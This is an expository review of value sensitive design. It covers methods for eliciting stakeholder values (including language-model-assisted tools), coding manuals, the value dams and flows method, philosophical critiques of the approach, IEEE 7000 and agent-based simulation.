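Friedman and colleagues still see a use for lists of values, partly because a list can help justify the work in a company where nobody normally discusses values. They treat interviews, sketches and participants' own scenarios as a complement to these lists.

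Woelfer's study partly supports Le Dantec's side. The researchers gave participants no list of values and no definition of safety, and learned about snitching. With a checklist, they might have filed the same story under "trust" or "physical safety" and lost the detail that mattered for the design. But people may not mention a value they take for granted or have never seen threatened. A sensible compromise would be to ask open questions first, then use the list to check for gaps. Settling the dispute would require comparing what teams find with and without a list.

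### Recent tools that use language models

In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) use a role-playing game instead of a list of values, because they argue that people often can't state their values until a difficult situation forces them to choose. Ten people aged 21 to 66, split into two groups, played as themselves through eight dilemmas about digital privacy. In one, an elderly concierge asks the players to help him set up an email account while they are hurrying to investigate a scam. A researcher ran the game, and the players kept diaries of their decisions and later discussed them in a group.

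The game exposed gaps between what people said and what they did. Some players who had described themselves as cautious took risks and noticed the contradiction only afterwards. One knew that sharing an email address was unwise but gave in to pressure from the group. Another refused to report the scam to the police because of past neglect by the authorities. A questionnaire about privacy might easily have missed this distrust. But the game also created some of the behaviour. One player gave away an email address to see what would happen next in the story.

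A language model, ChatGPT-4o, then turned each player's records into a written moral profile. To test the profiles, De Ninno and colleagues asked the players ten new yes-or-no questions a few days later, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a discount. They had the model predict the answers in three different set-ups:

| What the model had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
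| The player's records only | 51% |
| The records and a description of the game | 68% |
| The records, the description, and background and instructions from anthropology | 81% |

With ten players and ten questions each, the difference between the last two rows is about 13 answers. De Ninno and colleagues compared the three set-ups only with one another. Many of the questions have an obviously cautious answer, so a rule that always predicted caution might also have done well. The model did worst with a former law enforcement officer, predicting six of his ten answers correctly. He spoke confidently about security during the game but then said yes to the QR code. Even a perfect score would show only that a profile captures how someone behaves online, which isn't quite the same as what they value. The players' explanations of their actions are more useful to a designer than the percentages.

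*PerspectiveCoach* (Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman, 2026) describes a chatbot that trains software developers to understand a user's complaint. The developer reads the complaint, restates it in their own words and gets feedback, over five rounds. Eighteen front-end developers, half of them women, tried it with a real post about the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid in 2021. Their average ratings for qualities such as helping them consider other perspectives were between 4.58 and 4.74 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence, because the developers were paid, judged their own reflection and had no other tool to compare the chatbot with.

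The researchers also measured how closely each restatement matched the original. Most developers improved on their first attempt, but similarity in meaning was slightly lower at the final attempt than at the first, partly because the conversation had moved on to the developers' own responsibilities. In a separate study, four pairs of colleagues from a research group told each other about bad experiences with software and restated them. Their first attempts were closer to the original than the developers' were on all four measures. The gap was small for meaning (0.59 against 0.55 on a scale up to 1) and larger for wording. Unlike the developers, the pairs knew each other and chose their own stories. A high score didn't guarantee that people felt understood. One participant asked for changes to a restatement that scored above the median on every measure.

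PerspectiveCoach starts from a complaint that somebody had already written and that Olson and colleagues had collected in an earlier study, so it doesn't discover values. It may help a developer understand what a user has said, but no Muslim woman who had experienced the harassment was there to correct the developer or the chatbot. For the next version, the researchers propose inviting the original posters to write scenarios that they can edit or withdraw.

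In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 professional designers to choose one value from a list of ten, including autonomy, privacy, sustainability and trust. Each designer then had 20 minutes to sketch an AI product for other designers, with help from a tool such as ChatGPT. The most popular choice was efficiency, one of the traditional engineering criteria that value sensitive design was meant to supplement.

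Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suggest that the AI tools designers use every day had narrowed their imagination, because those tools readily produce ideas about efficiency. This is possible, but the designers picked their value before they opened the tool, and one of them gave constant deadlines at work as a simpler reason. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that worked without AI.

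There is more direct evidence that the tools influenced what came next. Thirteen of the 18 designers accepted the AI's early suggestions too readily, often because these sounded technically expert and seemed to match the chosen value. One designer chose autonomy and sketched a system that automatically checks whether designs meet an organisation's standards, but showed no way for a user to overrule it. Another designed a tool for making products more sustainable and didn't address the computing power it would need. Working with a single value may have hidden such conflicts. The researchers stress that the exercise wasn't a full value sensitive design process, which would have included stakeholders and competing values.

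Sixteen of the designers struggled to make their value concrete, but they were much better at noticing that something was wrong. One felt that the AI's proposals for user agency offered only the appearance of choice, but couldn't explain exactly why. If professional designers find it easier to recognise a harm than to describe an ideal, other people probably do too. This is a good reason to show people a specific feature and ask whether it is all right, rather than ask what they value.

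## Sorting the answers and weighing design options

Asking people about specific features leaves a team with hundreds of remarks, few of which name a value. Somebody has to classify "it's perfectly fine if we're not capturing people" as a remark about privacy. The team then has to turn its list of values into features it can build, and choose between features that some people want and others strongly dislike.

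### Coding manuals

A coding manual is a written set of rules for sorting people's answers. Friedman and colleagues describe the usual form, in which each category has a label, a definition and up to three sample responses, and broad categories contain narrower ones. Researchers take the categories partly from what people said and partly from their own earlier analysis of the subject. They can apply a manual to drawings and written stories as well as interviews.

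The manual for the plaza camera study was 36 pages long. Its privacy category covered any appeal to a person's right to decide what information about them reaches others, including remarks about anonymity, control and whether anyone had a legitimate need to know. The property category covered remarks about who owned the plaza and about owning one's own image. A technology category covered the argument that anybody could already put a camera there. A manual for online chat among owners of robotic dogs was 61 pages long, while one for the sketches of secure web connections was only 10.

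The results depend on where the researchers draw the line between categories. In the plaza manual, control over information counted as privacy, although control is very close to consent. A team that drew this line elsewhere might not have found that interviewees appealed to informed consent more often than to privacy.

To check that a manual is usable, two people code the same answers separately and compare results. The simple percentage of matches can mislead, especially for a rare category. Suppose two coders each mark 10 answers out of 100 as being about privacy, but agree on only five of them. They still match on 90 answers, because they agree that 85 have nothing to do with privacy. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

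κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each picked 10 of the 100 answers at random would agree on about 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). The observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than 90% suggests. Even a high kappa shows only that people can apply the manual consistently, not that its categories cover everything that matters.

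### Axies: people and a computer build a list together

Coding answers by hand is slow, and for a long time researchers had little software to help. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 published ways of building values into software. Of these, 31 tried to capture values from stakeholders or other sources. Only 14 of the 51 came with a tool that automated any of the work.

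Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) proposed *Axies*, a method that splits the job between a few people and a language-processing system. It starts from a large collection of opinions and produces a list of values for one context, such as the lifting of Covid restrictions. They used 59,461 opinions on Covid measures and 3,221 on energy policy in a single municipality, all written by Dutch citizens during policy consultations in spring 2020.

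Nobody could read all of the Covid comments, so the system chooses which ones to show. It converts each opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then measures how far each unread opinion is from the nearest opinion the group has already seen, or the nearest value the reader has already written down, and shows the one farthest away. For example, once a reader has added "mental health", comments about loneliness tend to move down the queue.

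After each opinion, the reader can add a value with some keywords, revise an earlier one or move on. Readers stop when several opinions in a row have led to no changes in their list. Three readers then meet to combine their lists. The system presents the two most similar values first, and the group merges them, rewords them or keeps both. Finally, the group writes a goal for each value, saying what someone who holds it wants. In the trials, reading took a little over an hour per person and the meeting about two hours.

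Two groups of three worked separately on the same material. These are their lists for Covid:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| First | Well-being, safety, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, autonomy, care, control |
| Second | Mental health, safety and health, economic security, acceptance of misbehaviour, pleasure, conformity, equality, belonging to a group, autonomy |

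The energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and regional benefits, none of which is among Schwartz's ten values. They also included "inevitability" and "distrust", which, like "feasibility" in the Covid list, are considerations that people raised but are not obviously values.

*What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) compared the Axies lists with Schwartz's. Two graduate students with a background in policy rated how useful citizens' preferences about each value would be to a policymaker. They rated values from the matching context clearly higher than Schwartz's values or those from the other context. Then 72 paid online workers labelled real opinions with values from one of the lists. They found Schwartz's values easier to understand than the energy values, but when labelling, they used the Axies lists more often and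 agreed with one another more, although agreement was low for every list.

The evidence that two groups will produce the same list is weaker. Liscio and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of values by dividing the number of opinions that workers had labelled with both by the number labelled with either. Every value overlapped with at least one value in the other group's list. But a single shared opinion is enough to count as overlap, and the researchers accept that this result needs better experiments. The six readers were also similar, since they all worked on research topics related to values, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35.

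Axies can find values that nobody had listed, but only if someone expressed them in the collected opinions. Liscio and colleagues point out that residents' opinions on Covid may not reflect the values of healthcare providers. It is also unclear how much the language processing helped, because no group did the same task without it.

### Extracting values from posts about chatbots

By 2025 a language model could label every post in a large collection. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 112,698 unique English-language social media posts that mentioned both a chatbot and mental health. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify the chatbot, the mental health condition, the writer's sentiment, how the writer saw the chatbot (for example, as practical help or a source of dependency) and the value involved. The model had to quote the words that supported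 its labels. The final analysis covered 38,277 entries.

Posts about autism raised identity far more often than expected, and they also raised freedom from bias and autonomy. Posts about anxiety raised calmness, and posts about depression raised accountability. Li and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build one chatbot for everyone. They suggest, for instance, letting autistic users and users with ADHD adjust the structure and tone of conversations.

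These differences are real but small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between condition and value was 0.09, compared with 0.18 between condition and the writer's view of the chatbot, and 0.27 between condition and sentiment. Someone's condition is therefore a rather weak predictor of which value their post will raise. With so many entries, even a slight association is statistically significant.

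Li and colleagues also looked for values and views that occur together more than chance would predict, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(value and view) / (P(value) × P(view))]

The researchers calculated pointwise mutual information separately for positive and negative posts, then subtracted the negative score from the positive one. A large positive difference means that the link between two labels is stronger among satisfied users. Three pairs tied for the highest score in the study, 3.21: identity and seeing the chatbot as human-like, privacy and dependency, and accountability and social impact. Pointwise mutual information tends to exaggerate links between rare labels, so some of these scores may rest on very few posts.

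Two researchers checked the model's labels on 100 posts and reported agreement of 0.95 for values, where 1 is perfect. However, they were accepting or rejecting labels the model had already chosen. This is easier than labelling a post from scratch, and people may go along with a plausible suggestion. Labelling the same posts without seeing the model's choices would have been a stricter test.

The larger limitation for discovering values is that Li and colleagues gave the model a list of twelve from the literature on value sensitive design. The model could count how often people raised those values, but it couldn't add others. The researchers were more flexible with users' views of the chatbot, starting with a few themes and adding more after reading a sample of the results. Because of this limitation on values, the older Axies method is better suited to finding them, even though its language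 model was much weaker. A team could combine the two methods by having a current model propose new values from all the posts, then asking people to merge and challenge them.

### From a value to a design requirement

In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy as a way to get from a value such as privacy or identity to something an engineer can build. The value is at the top, followed by norms that define what respecting it means in a particular setting, and then by specific design requirements.

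Delft Design for Values (2018), in a blog post, recounts van de Poel's example of housing for laying hens:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Animal welfare |
| Norms | Hens have enough living space; laying nests are present |
| Requirements for living space | At least 450 cm² of floor per hen; a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area |

Designers can also start with the requirements at the bottom and ask what each one is for. This can reveal a value that an existing design serves but nobody wrote down.

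The hierarchy makes it easier to see where people disagree. One critic might accept that space is the right norm but say that 450 cm², less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, is too little. Another might say that welfare means being able to scratch and forage, so a bigger cage would not solve the problem. The blog post raises much the same concern, that other conceptions of animal welfare might have led to other norms. It describes the lack of a separate level for these conceptions in van de Poel's diagram as regrettable.

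Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives this step more attention. He describes three conceptions of privacy and what each would mean for a health app:

| What privacy means | What the app needs |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously where possible, and delete it after a time |
| Control | Let users decide who sees which data, and change their minds later |
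| Contextual integrity (information flows only where people find it appropriate) | Build in rules about sharing, so that a doctor can see what an employer can't |

Two people who both tell an interviewer that they value privacy may therefore want quite different apps. People also sometimes agree on a requirement but disagree about the reasons for it, which van de Poel, borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, calls an overlapping consensus. So a team that only needs to choose between features can ask people about the features themselves.

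### Value dams and flows

Value dams and flows is a method for choosing between design options. The team first drops the value dams, which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. It then gives priority to the value flows, which are the remaining options that a good percentage of stakeholders like. The team therefore drops an option that many stakeholders like if even a few strongly object to it.

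Suppose that the makers of TrayCheck, the invented canteen system, ask 20 people about four features. Each person can strongly object to a feature, like it, or do neither. The figures are also invented:

| Feature | Strongly object | Like |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy warnings | 0 (0%) | 12 (60%) |
| Popularity scores for dishes | 1 (5%) | 9 (45%) |
| Alerts to parents | 2 (10%) | 15 (75%) |
| Camera record of every meal | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) |

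The team decides to drop any feature to which at least 10% strongly object, and to favour any remaining feature that at least 50% like. It drops the camera record and the alerts to parents, even though the alerts are the most popular feature of all. It favours the allergy warnings. The popularity scores survive without getting priority. Other thresholds give other products:

| Drop at | Favour at | Dropped | Favoured |
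|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | Alerts, camera record | Allergy warnings |
| 5% | 50% | Scores, alerts, camera record | Allergy warnings |
| 15% | 50% | Camera record | Allergy warnings, alerts |
| 10% | 40% | Alerts, camera record | Allergy warnings, scores |
| 10% | 75% | Alerts, camera record | None |

The allergy warnings do well under most of these rules and the camera record fails under all of them, so the team can be fairly confident about both. But the result for the alerts depends on a choice that nobody would notice in a final report. If the rule said "more than 10%" instead of "at least 10%", the alerts would go from being dropped to being the most favoured feature.

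Chance can also affect whether a feature passes. If exactly one in ten of all the people affected strongly objects to a feature, a random sample of 20 would include fewer than two objectors about 39% of the time, and the feature would pass. A team should therefore try several thresholds and treat a feature as undecided if it keeps switching between passing and failing.

### Heart implants, teenagers' phones and a code library

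Researchers used value dams and flows in three of the main studies that Friedman and colleagues cite. In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) interviewed 13 people with implanted heart devices about eight mock-ups of security systems. Besides the bracelet and the password tattoos, these included an electronic wristband, security built into the implant, and a separate device that medical staff would use to switch on the implant's wireless connection. The researchers used value dams and flows to eliminate the approaches that patients found objectionable.

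An engineer comparing the systems only on how well they kept attackers out would have had no reason to drop those approaches. But with 13 patients, each one is 7.7% of the sample, so one patient can remove an option if the threshold is 7%, and two can if it is 10%. The sample could also easily miss an objection, because if one patient in twenty would strongly object to a system, a random group of 13 would include no such person about half the time.

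Czeskis and colleagues (2010) used dams and flows to work out when the application for monitoring teenagers shouldn't collect certain data or pass it to parents. Setting such conditions is more precise than accepting or rejecting a whole feature. For example, an application could report a teenager's location in an emergency but keep it private on an ordinary evening.

Miller and colleagues (2007) worked with a large software company on a shared library of code and technical knowledge. Contributing to the library or asking questions in it could affect an employee's reputation, since a question can reveal what someone doesn't know. The team also had to consider privacy and employees' awareness of what their colleagues were doing. It used dams and flows to choose technical features and company policies together. The possible features included anonymous posts and feedback on how often people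 used a contribution. Managers also had to set a policy on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

The company's case shows why it can be a mistake to test a feature separately from the rules around it. An employee might welcome a count of how often colleagues reuse her code, but object strongly if her manager could use it to set her pay. If the team asks only about the count, she has no way to raise that objection. Friedman and colleagues report that the chosen features and policies together addressed the concerns about reputation.

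### Who sets the thresholds, and should a few people have a veto?

Friedman and colleagues say that researchers have used thresholds of around 7–10% for dams, but that how to choose a suitable one is still an open question, so in practice the research team decides. The team also decides whom to ask, which can matter more than the percentage. Suppose that the 20 people in the TrayCheck example were 16 adults and four pupils, and that both people who strongly opposed parent alerts were pupils, which is half of the pupils asked. If the team had asked 196 adults and the same four pupils, and no adult had objected, the two objections would have come to 1% and the alerts would have passed easily.

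A team can avoid this by applying the threshold to each stakeholder group separately, but then it has to decide what counts as a group. It should at least set its thresholds and groups before it sees the answers. Otherwise it can adjust them, perhaps without meaning to, until it can keep its favourite feature.

The case for a veto is strongest when people can't escape the technology. Denning and colleagues point out that someone can turn off an external device or leave a room full of sensors, but an implant is always in use, even when the patient is unconscious. A veto also protects people whom bargaining might leave out. As van de Poel notes, negotiated compromises tend to favour powerful stakeholders over marginalised ones and future generations. Little is lost by a veto if the remaining options are nearly as good as the rejected one.

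But dropping an option can also hurt someone. If two parents strongly objected to the allergy warnings, the 10% rule would remove the warnings, and a child with a serious allergy would lose a protection that most people wanted. The method counts strong objections regardless of their basis, so an objection from prejudice has the same effect as one from fear of harm. People who know the rule also have a reason to exaggerate their objections. A veto makes it easy to block new features, which favours what already exists, even if it is worse. These problems arise whether or not majority liking has moral weight.

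A small minority should probably be able to pause a feature until the team finds out why they object. Their reasons will often suggest a workaround. A patient who hates the idea of a tattoo may not mind other patients choosing one, in which case the hospital can offer it as one of several systems. Pupils who object to the parent alerts might accept them if they covered only allergies and not everything on the tray.

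If no such change is possible, a permanent veto seems justified when the objectors would suffer serious harm and can't opt out, and others would still have a reasonable alternative. A camera over the canteen tables comes close to meeting these conditions, since pupils can avoid it only by eating somewhere else. A popularity score for lentil stew does not, although the team should still ask the cook about it.

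## Telling moral values from preferences

The value dams and flows method gives objections based on prejudice the same weight as objections based on fear of harm. Critics similarly complain that value sensitive design as a whole can show what people want but not whether designers ought to provide it.

Suppose a company plans to sell linked doorbell cameras to a whole street. Ninety of the 100 residents say they would value a warning whenever someone who "doesn't belong" walks past. A larger survey could make the company more certain of the 90% figure, but it couldn't show whether the cameras should flag a delivery driver as a stranger.

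### The argument of Manders-Huits

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits gave this complaint its best-known form in *What Values in Design?* (2011). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Value sensitive design identifies values by asking the people affected what they value.
2. Their answers are facts about what they do value.
3. Such facts don't settle what a designer ought to support.
4. Getting from these facts to what a designer ought to support takes an explicit ethical theory.

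Value sensitive design doesn't commit to any ethical theory, so Manders-Huits concludes that it needs to add one. Without one, it has no way to distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims" (quoted in Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025, *Design Patterns for the Common Good*).

Premise 1 is only partly true, because projects don't always get their values by asking people. In its project on web browser cookies, Friedman's team took its criteria for informed consent from the Belmont Report, not from a survey of web users. The argument applies best to projects that get their values from interviews.

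Premise 3 is much harder to deny, and some researchers build it into their approach. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability and calls for moral scrutiny of stakeholders' values. The residents' cameras would be socially accepted on their own street. But moral scrutiny requires a standard, which Manders-Huits says is missing.

Designers who treat every answer as a value risk including trivial preferences. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* criticizes some writers for counting morning tea and a walk in the woods as values, and proposes that moral values are those that override others. Most designers can already tell that privacy matters more than tea without this definition. It also doesn't help much in a real dispute, where people disagree about whether privacy should override cost or safety.

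The other, more serious problem is that people can sincerely regard something as a moral value when it is wrong. The residents, for example, might see keeping strangers away as a duty to their neighbours. Asking them "why?" would reveal their reasons, but somebody would still have to judge those reasons.

Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren extended the argument in *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments* (2018). In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, Jacobs groups the main criticisms of value sensitive design into three: practitioners hide their own voice and so claim a moral authority they haven't earned, they base designs on stakeholders' values without asking whether people ought to hold those values, and they have no moral justification for the trade-offs they make.

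Even if every value on the list were beyond reproach, designers would still need a reason for favouring one over another. For example, a parent's concern for safety and a teenager's wish for independence are both respectable. A 10% threshold for strong objections produces a decision without giving a reason to favour either value.

Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend a "mid-level" theory, which is more specific than a grand theory such as utilitarianism but more general than a judgement about one product. Examples from medical ethics are the principles that doctors should respect patients' autonomy and avoid harm. People who disagree about the foundations of morality can often accept such principles, although they may rank them differently.

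### Three replies

One reply is that designers should state and defend their own moral commitments. *Values and Pragmatic Action* (Manders-Huits and Zimmer, 2009) describes two attempts to bring ethics into technical design teams. According to the review *Ethics and Values in Design*, the paper suggests that a project should declare its moral stance and make someone on the team its values advocate. The advocate discovers and clarifies values, and also deliberately builds them into the design.

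On its own, this reply contradicts premise 4, that a designer needs an ethical theory. The doorbell company's designer could refuse to make the doorbell flag passers-by because people who have done nothing wrong shouldn't come under suspicion. This is a moral reason that others can dispute, and the designer doesn't have to choose between Kant and Mill to give it. But the company pays the designer, so a commitment that threatens sales may not last long.

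Friedman and Hendry defend openness to many moral theories. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* reports that they decline to adopt a single theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". They also decline to say definitively whether any values are universal, although Friedman had earlier held that some are. On their view, theories are useful, but the part of premise 4 that calls for one particular theory is wrong. The doorbell warnings may be wrong under several theories for different reasons, which would make that conclusion more secure than any one theory could. When the theories conflict, though, a team can pick whichever one permits what it already wanted to build.

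A third reply relies on public deliberation. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* argues for a procedural ethics, in which a choice of values is legitimate because it results from a fair process of public reasoning. This denies premise 4, because it replaces a theory about which values are right with a procedure. It also casts doubt on premise 2. If residents and delivery drivers have had to give one another reasons and answer objections, their conclusion reflects more than what each of them happened to want.

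But the organisers have to decide who takes part, and any rule for deciding this is itself a moral premise. The drivers lose if only residents can vote, and the residents may lose if the vote is open to everyone who walks down the street. Even a fair process can also reach a bad decision.

Manders-Huits is right that interviews can't settle what designers ought to do, but premise 4 is too strong. People often have good reasons for a moral judgement without a general theory behind it, and philosophers test their theories partly against such judgements. Designers do need an explicit moral reason, though, especially when they favour one group's values over another's. Critics still find this lacking. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, from 2026, lists the difficulty of telling defensible values from user preferences as the main limitation of value sensitive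 design.

### Capabilities as a source of values

Jacobs's own proposal, capability sensitive design, takes its moral standard from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something worthwhile. Nussbaum lists ten that she thinks every society owes its members: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; a relationship with other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings.

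This gives designers a reason to look beyond what people say they want, since people often adjust their wishes to what they can get. Suppose a woman has lived for years in a care home where staff walk in without knocking. She tells an interviewer that a camera in her room wouldn't bother her. A designer who uses Nussbaum's list would still ask whether the woman can control who sees her undressed.

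The approach also takes account of differences between people. A fall alarm that responds only to speech lets most residents call for help, but not someone whose speech is unclear after a stroke. Counting the rooms that have an alarm would not reveal this difference.

For Nussbaum, a capability is an opportunity, which people are free not to use. The designer could therefore give the woman a switch and let her leave the camera on, which addresses the concern that overriding what she says about it might be paternalistic. It is harder to know what to do when two capabilities conflict, for example if switching off the camera puts her health at risk. Nussbaum wants everyone to have at least a minimum of all ten, so designers can't use her list to decide which to give up. Her list is also ready-made, and may steer what designers notice as other lists do.

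### Starting from virtues

Virtue ethicists judge an action by the character it expresses and develops. In *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design* (2019), Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn propose that designers start from virtues instead of values. They apply the idea to military drones, focusing on the people and institutions around the aircraft. Umbrello replies in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* that designers can use both together.

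Conwill and colleagues apply virtue ethics to interface details. They look for designs that recur in everyday technology, judge them by the virtues of a chosen tradition, and write up the good ones as design patterns, meaning reusable solutions to common problems. The original designers probably meant to make their products easy to use and promoted a virtue by accident.

For their trial, Conwill and colleagues chose Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine concerned with human dignity and the common good, and documented seven patterns for social media. They then interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who mostly agreed that the patterns expressed the intended virtues. The interviewees particularly liked how the patterns encouraged intentional conversations and personal connections.

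These interviews show that professionals can recognise a virtue in a design, but not whether people who use the design become any kinder, which is what a virtue ethicist would most want to know. Conwill and colleagues say that their method works with any virtue tradition, including Buddhism and Confucianism. A team therefore has to choose a tradition before it can judge a design, and the method has no procedure for choosing one.

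### IEEE 7000 and its questions about values

The IEEE 7000 standard makes ethical theory part of an engineering process. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers released it in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The standard drew on value-based engineering, an approach associated with Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. The approach is now also a practical way to carry out the standard. In 2024 the City of Vienna announced that it would use value-based engineering to improve its web portal for residents.

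A team begins by describing the planned system, the setting and the stakeholders. It then looks for values by asking questions based on three ethical theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, virtue ethics by character, and deontology by duties that hold whatever the consequences. Here are the questions with invented answers for TrayCheck, the imaginary canteen system:

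| Theory | What the team asks | Possible answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | What benefits and harms could widespread use bring to direct and indirect stakeholders? | Cooks with low popularity scores lose their jobs | Job security |
| Virtue ethics | How could long-term use affect people's character? | Pupils stop sharing food because the system reports it | Generosity |
| Deontology | Which of your principles, that you would want everyone to follow, could the system support or undermine? | Nobody should record children without a good reason | Privacy |

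Value-based engineering adds a perspective from the local culture, such as a religious or philosophical tradition. The team then groups the answers by value, ranks the groups and turns them into requirements. A requirement can be technical, such as deleting the camera's pictures after each meal, or organisational, such as barring head teachers from using popularity scores to assess cooks. An organisation should be willing to abandon its investment if it can't resolve the ethical problems.

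Under the standard, the team asks each theory's questions without accepting its conclusions. A utilitarian would add up the benefits and harms, and might approve of TrayCheck if the gain to pupils outweighed the loss of a few cooks' jobs. A deontologist might reject it because of the recording alone. The team only lists both concerns, so it doesn't have to choose a theory, but it still needs another reason for how it ranks privacy against pupils' health.

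### Do the questions find more values?

Kathrin Bednar and Spiekermann tested these questions on 71 master's students in information systems. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) compares the results for the three theories with one another, and *The Power of Ethics* (2023) compares them with the results of product roadmapping. Roadmapping is a common business method for planning a product's features over time, based on customers, competitors and new technology.

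Twelve students worked on an app for bicycle couriers and 24 on a smart teddy bear. The other 35, in 18 teams, worked on a telemedicine system that a start-up was developing. All of them had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and then drew up a roadmap. Later they had six hours on the three ethical theories and answered the questions about the same product. Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea only the first time a student or team mentioned it, so the figures for the ethics questions cover only new ideas:

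| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.33 | 4.94 |

The kinds of value also differed. These percentages include repeated ideas and leave out those that fell between two kinds:

| Kind of value | Example | Roadmap (291 ideas) | Ethics questions (1,264 ideas) |
|---|---|---|---|
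| Technical | Ease of use | 61.9% | 4.7% |
| Economic | Efficiency | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Individual | Free time | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Social | Human contact | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Environmental | A greener city | 0% | 1.1% |

Students came up with the most new ideas about values when they used utilitarianism (9.33 on average), followed by virtue ethics (5.94) and deontology (2.50). They used deontology last, after they had already given many of their ideas, and more than half of their deontological answers repeated earlier ones. But the order doesn't fully explain the result, because deontology also produced the fewest ideas in a pilot study where it came second in the order.

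Students identified 44 of the study's 47 virtues when answering the question about character. They wondered, for example, whether a child who always had a digital companion would lose courage without it. This concern would be unlikely to come up in ordinary product planning, and it isn't on value sensitive design's starter list either.

Bednar and Spiekermann also measured how unusual each student's or team's ideas were:

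originality = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

Here k is the number of ideas and each s is the share of participants working on the same product who had that idea. The average was 0.30 for the roadmaps and 0.60 for the ethics questions, so a typical roadmap idea occurred to 70% of participants and a typical idea from the ethics questions to 40%. This comparison probably favours the ethics questions, because their answers excluded any common value, such as security, that the student had already put in the roadmap. This left a higher proportion of unusual ideas.

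The most striking result, ten harms against none, may be partly due to the instructions. For the roadmap, students had to list the product's core characteristics, the technology these required and anything they could learn from competitors, whereas for the utilitarian question they had to list harms. They may have been able to think of harms during the roadmapping but not seen it as part of the task. All the students did both tasks, so the study needed a comparison group that drew up a roadmap and then answered a plain question such as "What could go wrong, and for whom?" without any lectures on ethics.

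The telemedicine case suggests that plain instructions can make a difference. Those teams had to list the people affected before they drew up their roadmap. In the roadmap they mentioned 3.94 stakeholder groups on average, compared with 1.58 for students working on the teddy bear and 1.42 for those working on the courier app. The telemedicine teams also had more ideas about values. However, they worked on a different product and mostly in pairs, which could explain some of the gap.

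The study shows that the questions prompted students to think of values they had left out of an ordinary product plan, but not whether those values matter to the people affected, because the students imagined the couriers, children and patients instead of talking to them. Experienced product managers might have put more into their roadmaps than the students did. Spiekermann was also testing an approach she had helped to create, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

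The three questions drew few environmental values from students. Bednar and Spiekermann describe only one, a greener city where bicycles replace motor vehicles for food deliveries. They point out that students could have considered the waste from smart toys or the carbon emissions from AI features. None of the questions mentions nature, and the theories behind them have mostly focused on people. Value sensitive design's starter list includes environmental sustainability, so a quick check against that list would have exposed the gap.

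The questions also did not reliably separate moral values from preferences. Four of the 18 telemedicine teams named efficiency in answer to the deontological question, which should have been the strictest filter because it asked for principles that students would want as universal laws. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* warns that people in business can mistake profit, innovation or growth for an ethical principle merely because it is the corporate norm.

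## Simulations whose agents act on values

Interviews, cards and ethical questions collect values from one person or team at a time. But some value tensions appear only when many people act on their values at once and respond to one another. Researchers study these tensions with agent-based models, computer simulations in which group outcomes emerge as many agents follow rules and affect one another. An agent can represent a person or an organisation.

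Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Assisted Ethics?*, explain how such a model works, using a care home as their example. The program stores each agent's state as a set of numbers, such as a resident's location and destination, and applies rules to these numbers at every step. One rule might move a resident a little closer to her destination. Some rules include chance because people don't always behave the same way, so researchers run the model many times and average the results. They can then estimate how many steps residents usually need to reach the dining room. This figure results from the floor plan and the rules together, so an architect could compare it for two floor plans before either is built.

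### Why simulate people together

Suppose 100 parents can each switch on alerts from TrayCheck, the invented canteen system. Nobody wants to seem negligent, so each parent switches them on once enough others have. One parent needs no encouragement, another waits for one other parent, another for two, and so on up to a parent who waits for 99. The alerts spread one parent at a time until all 100 have them. But if the parent who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, only the first parent switches them on. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same argument about riots.

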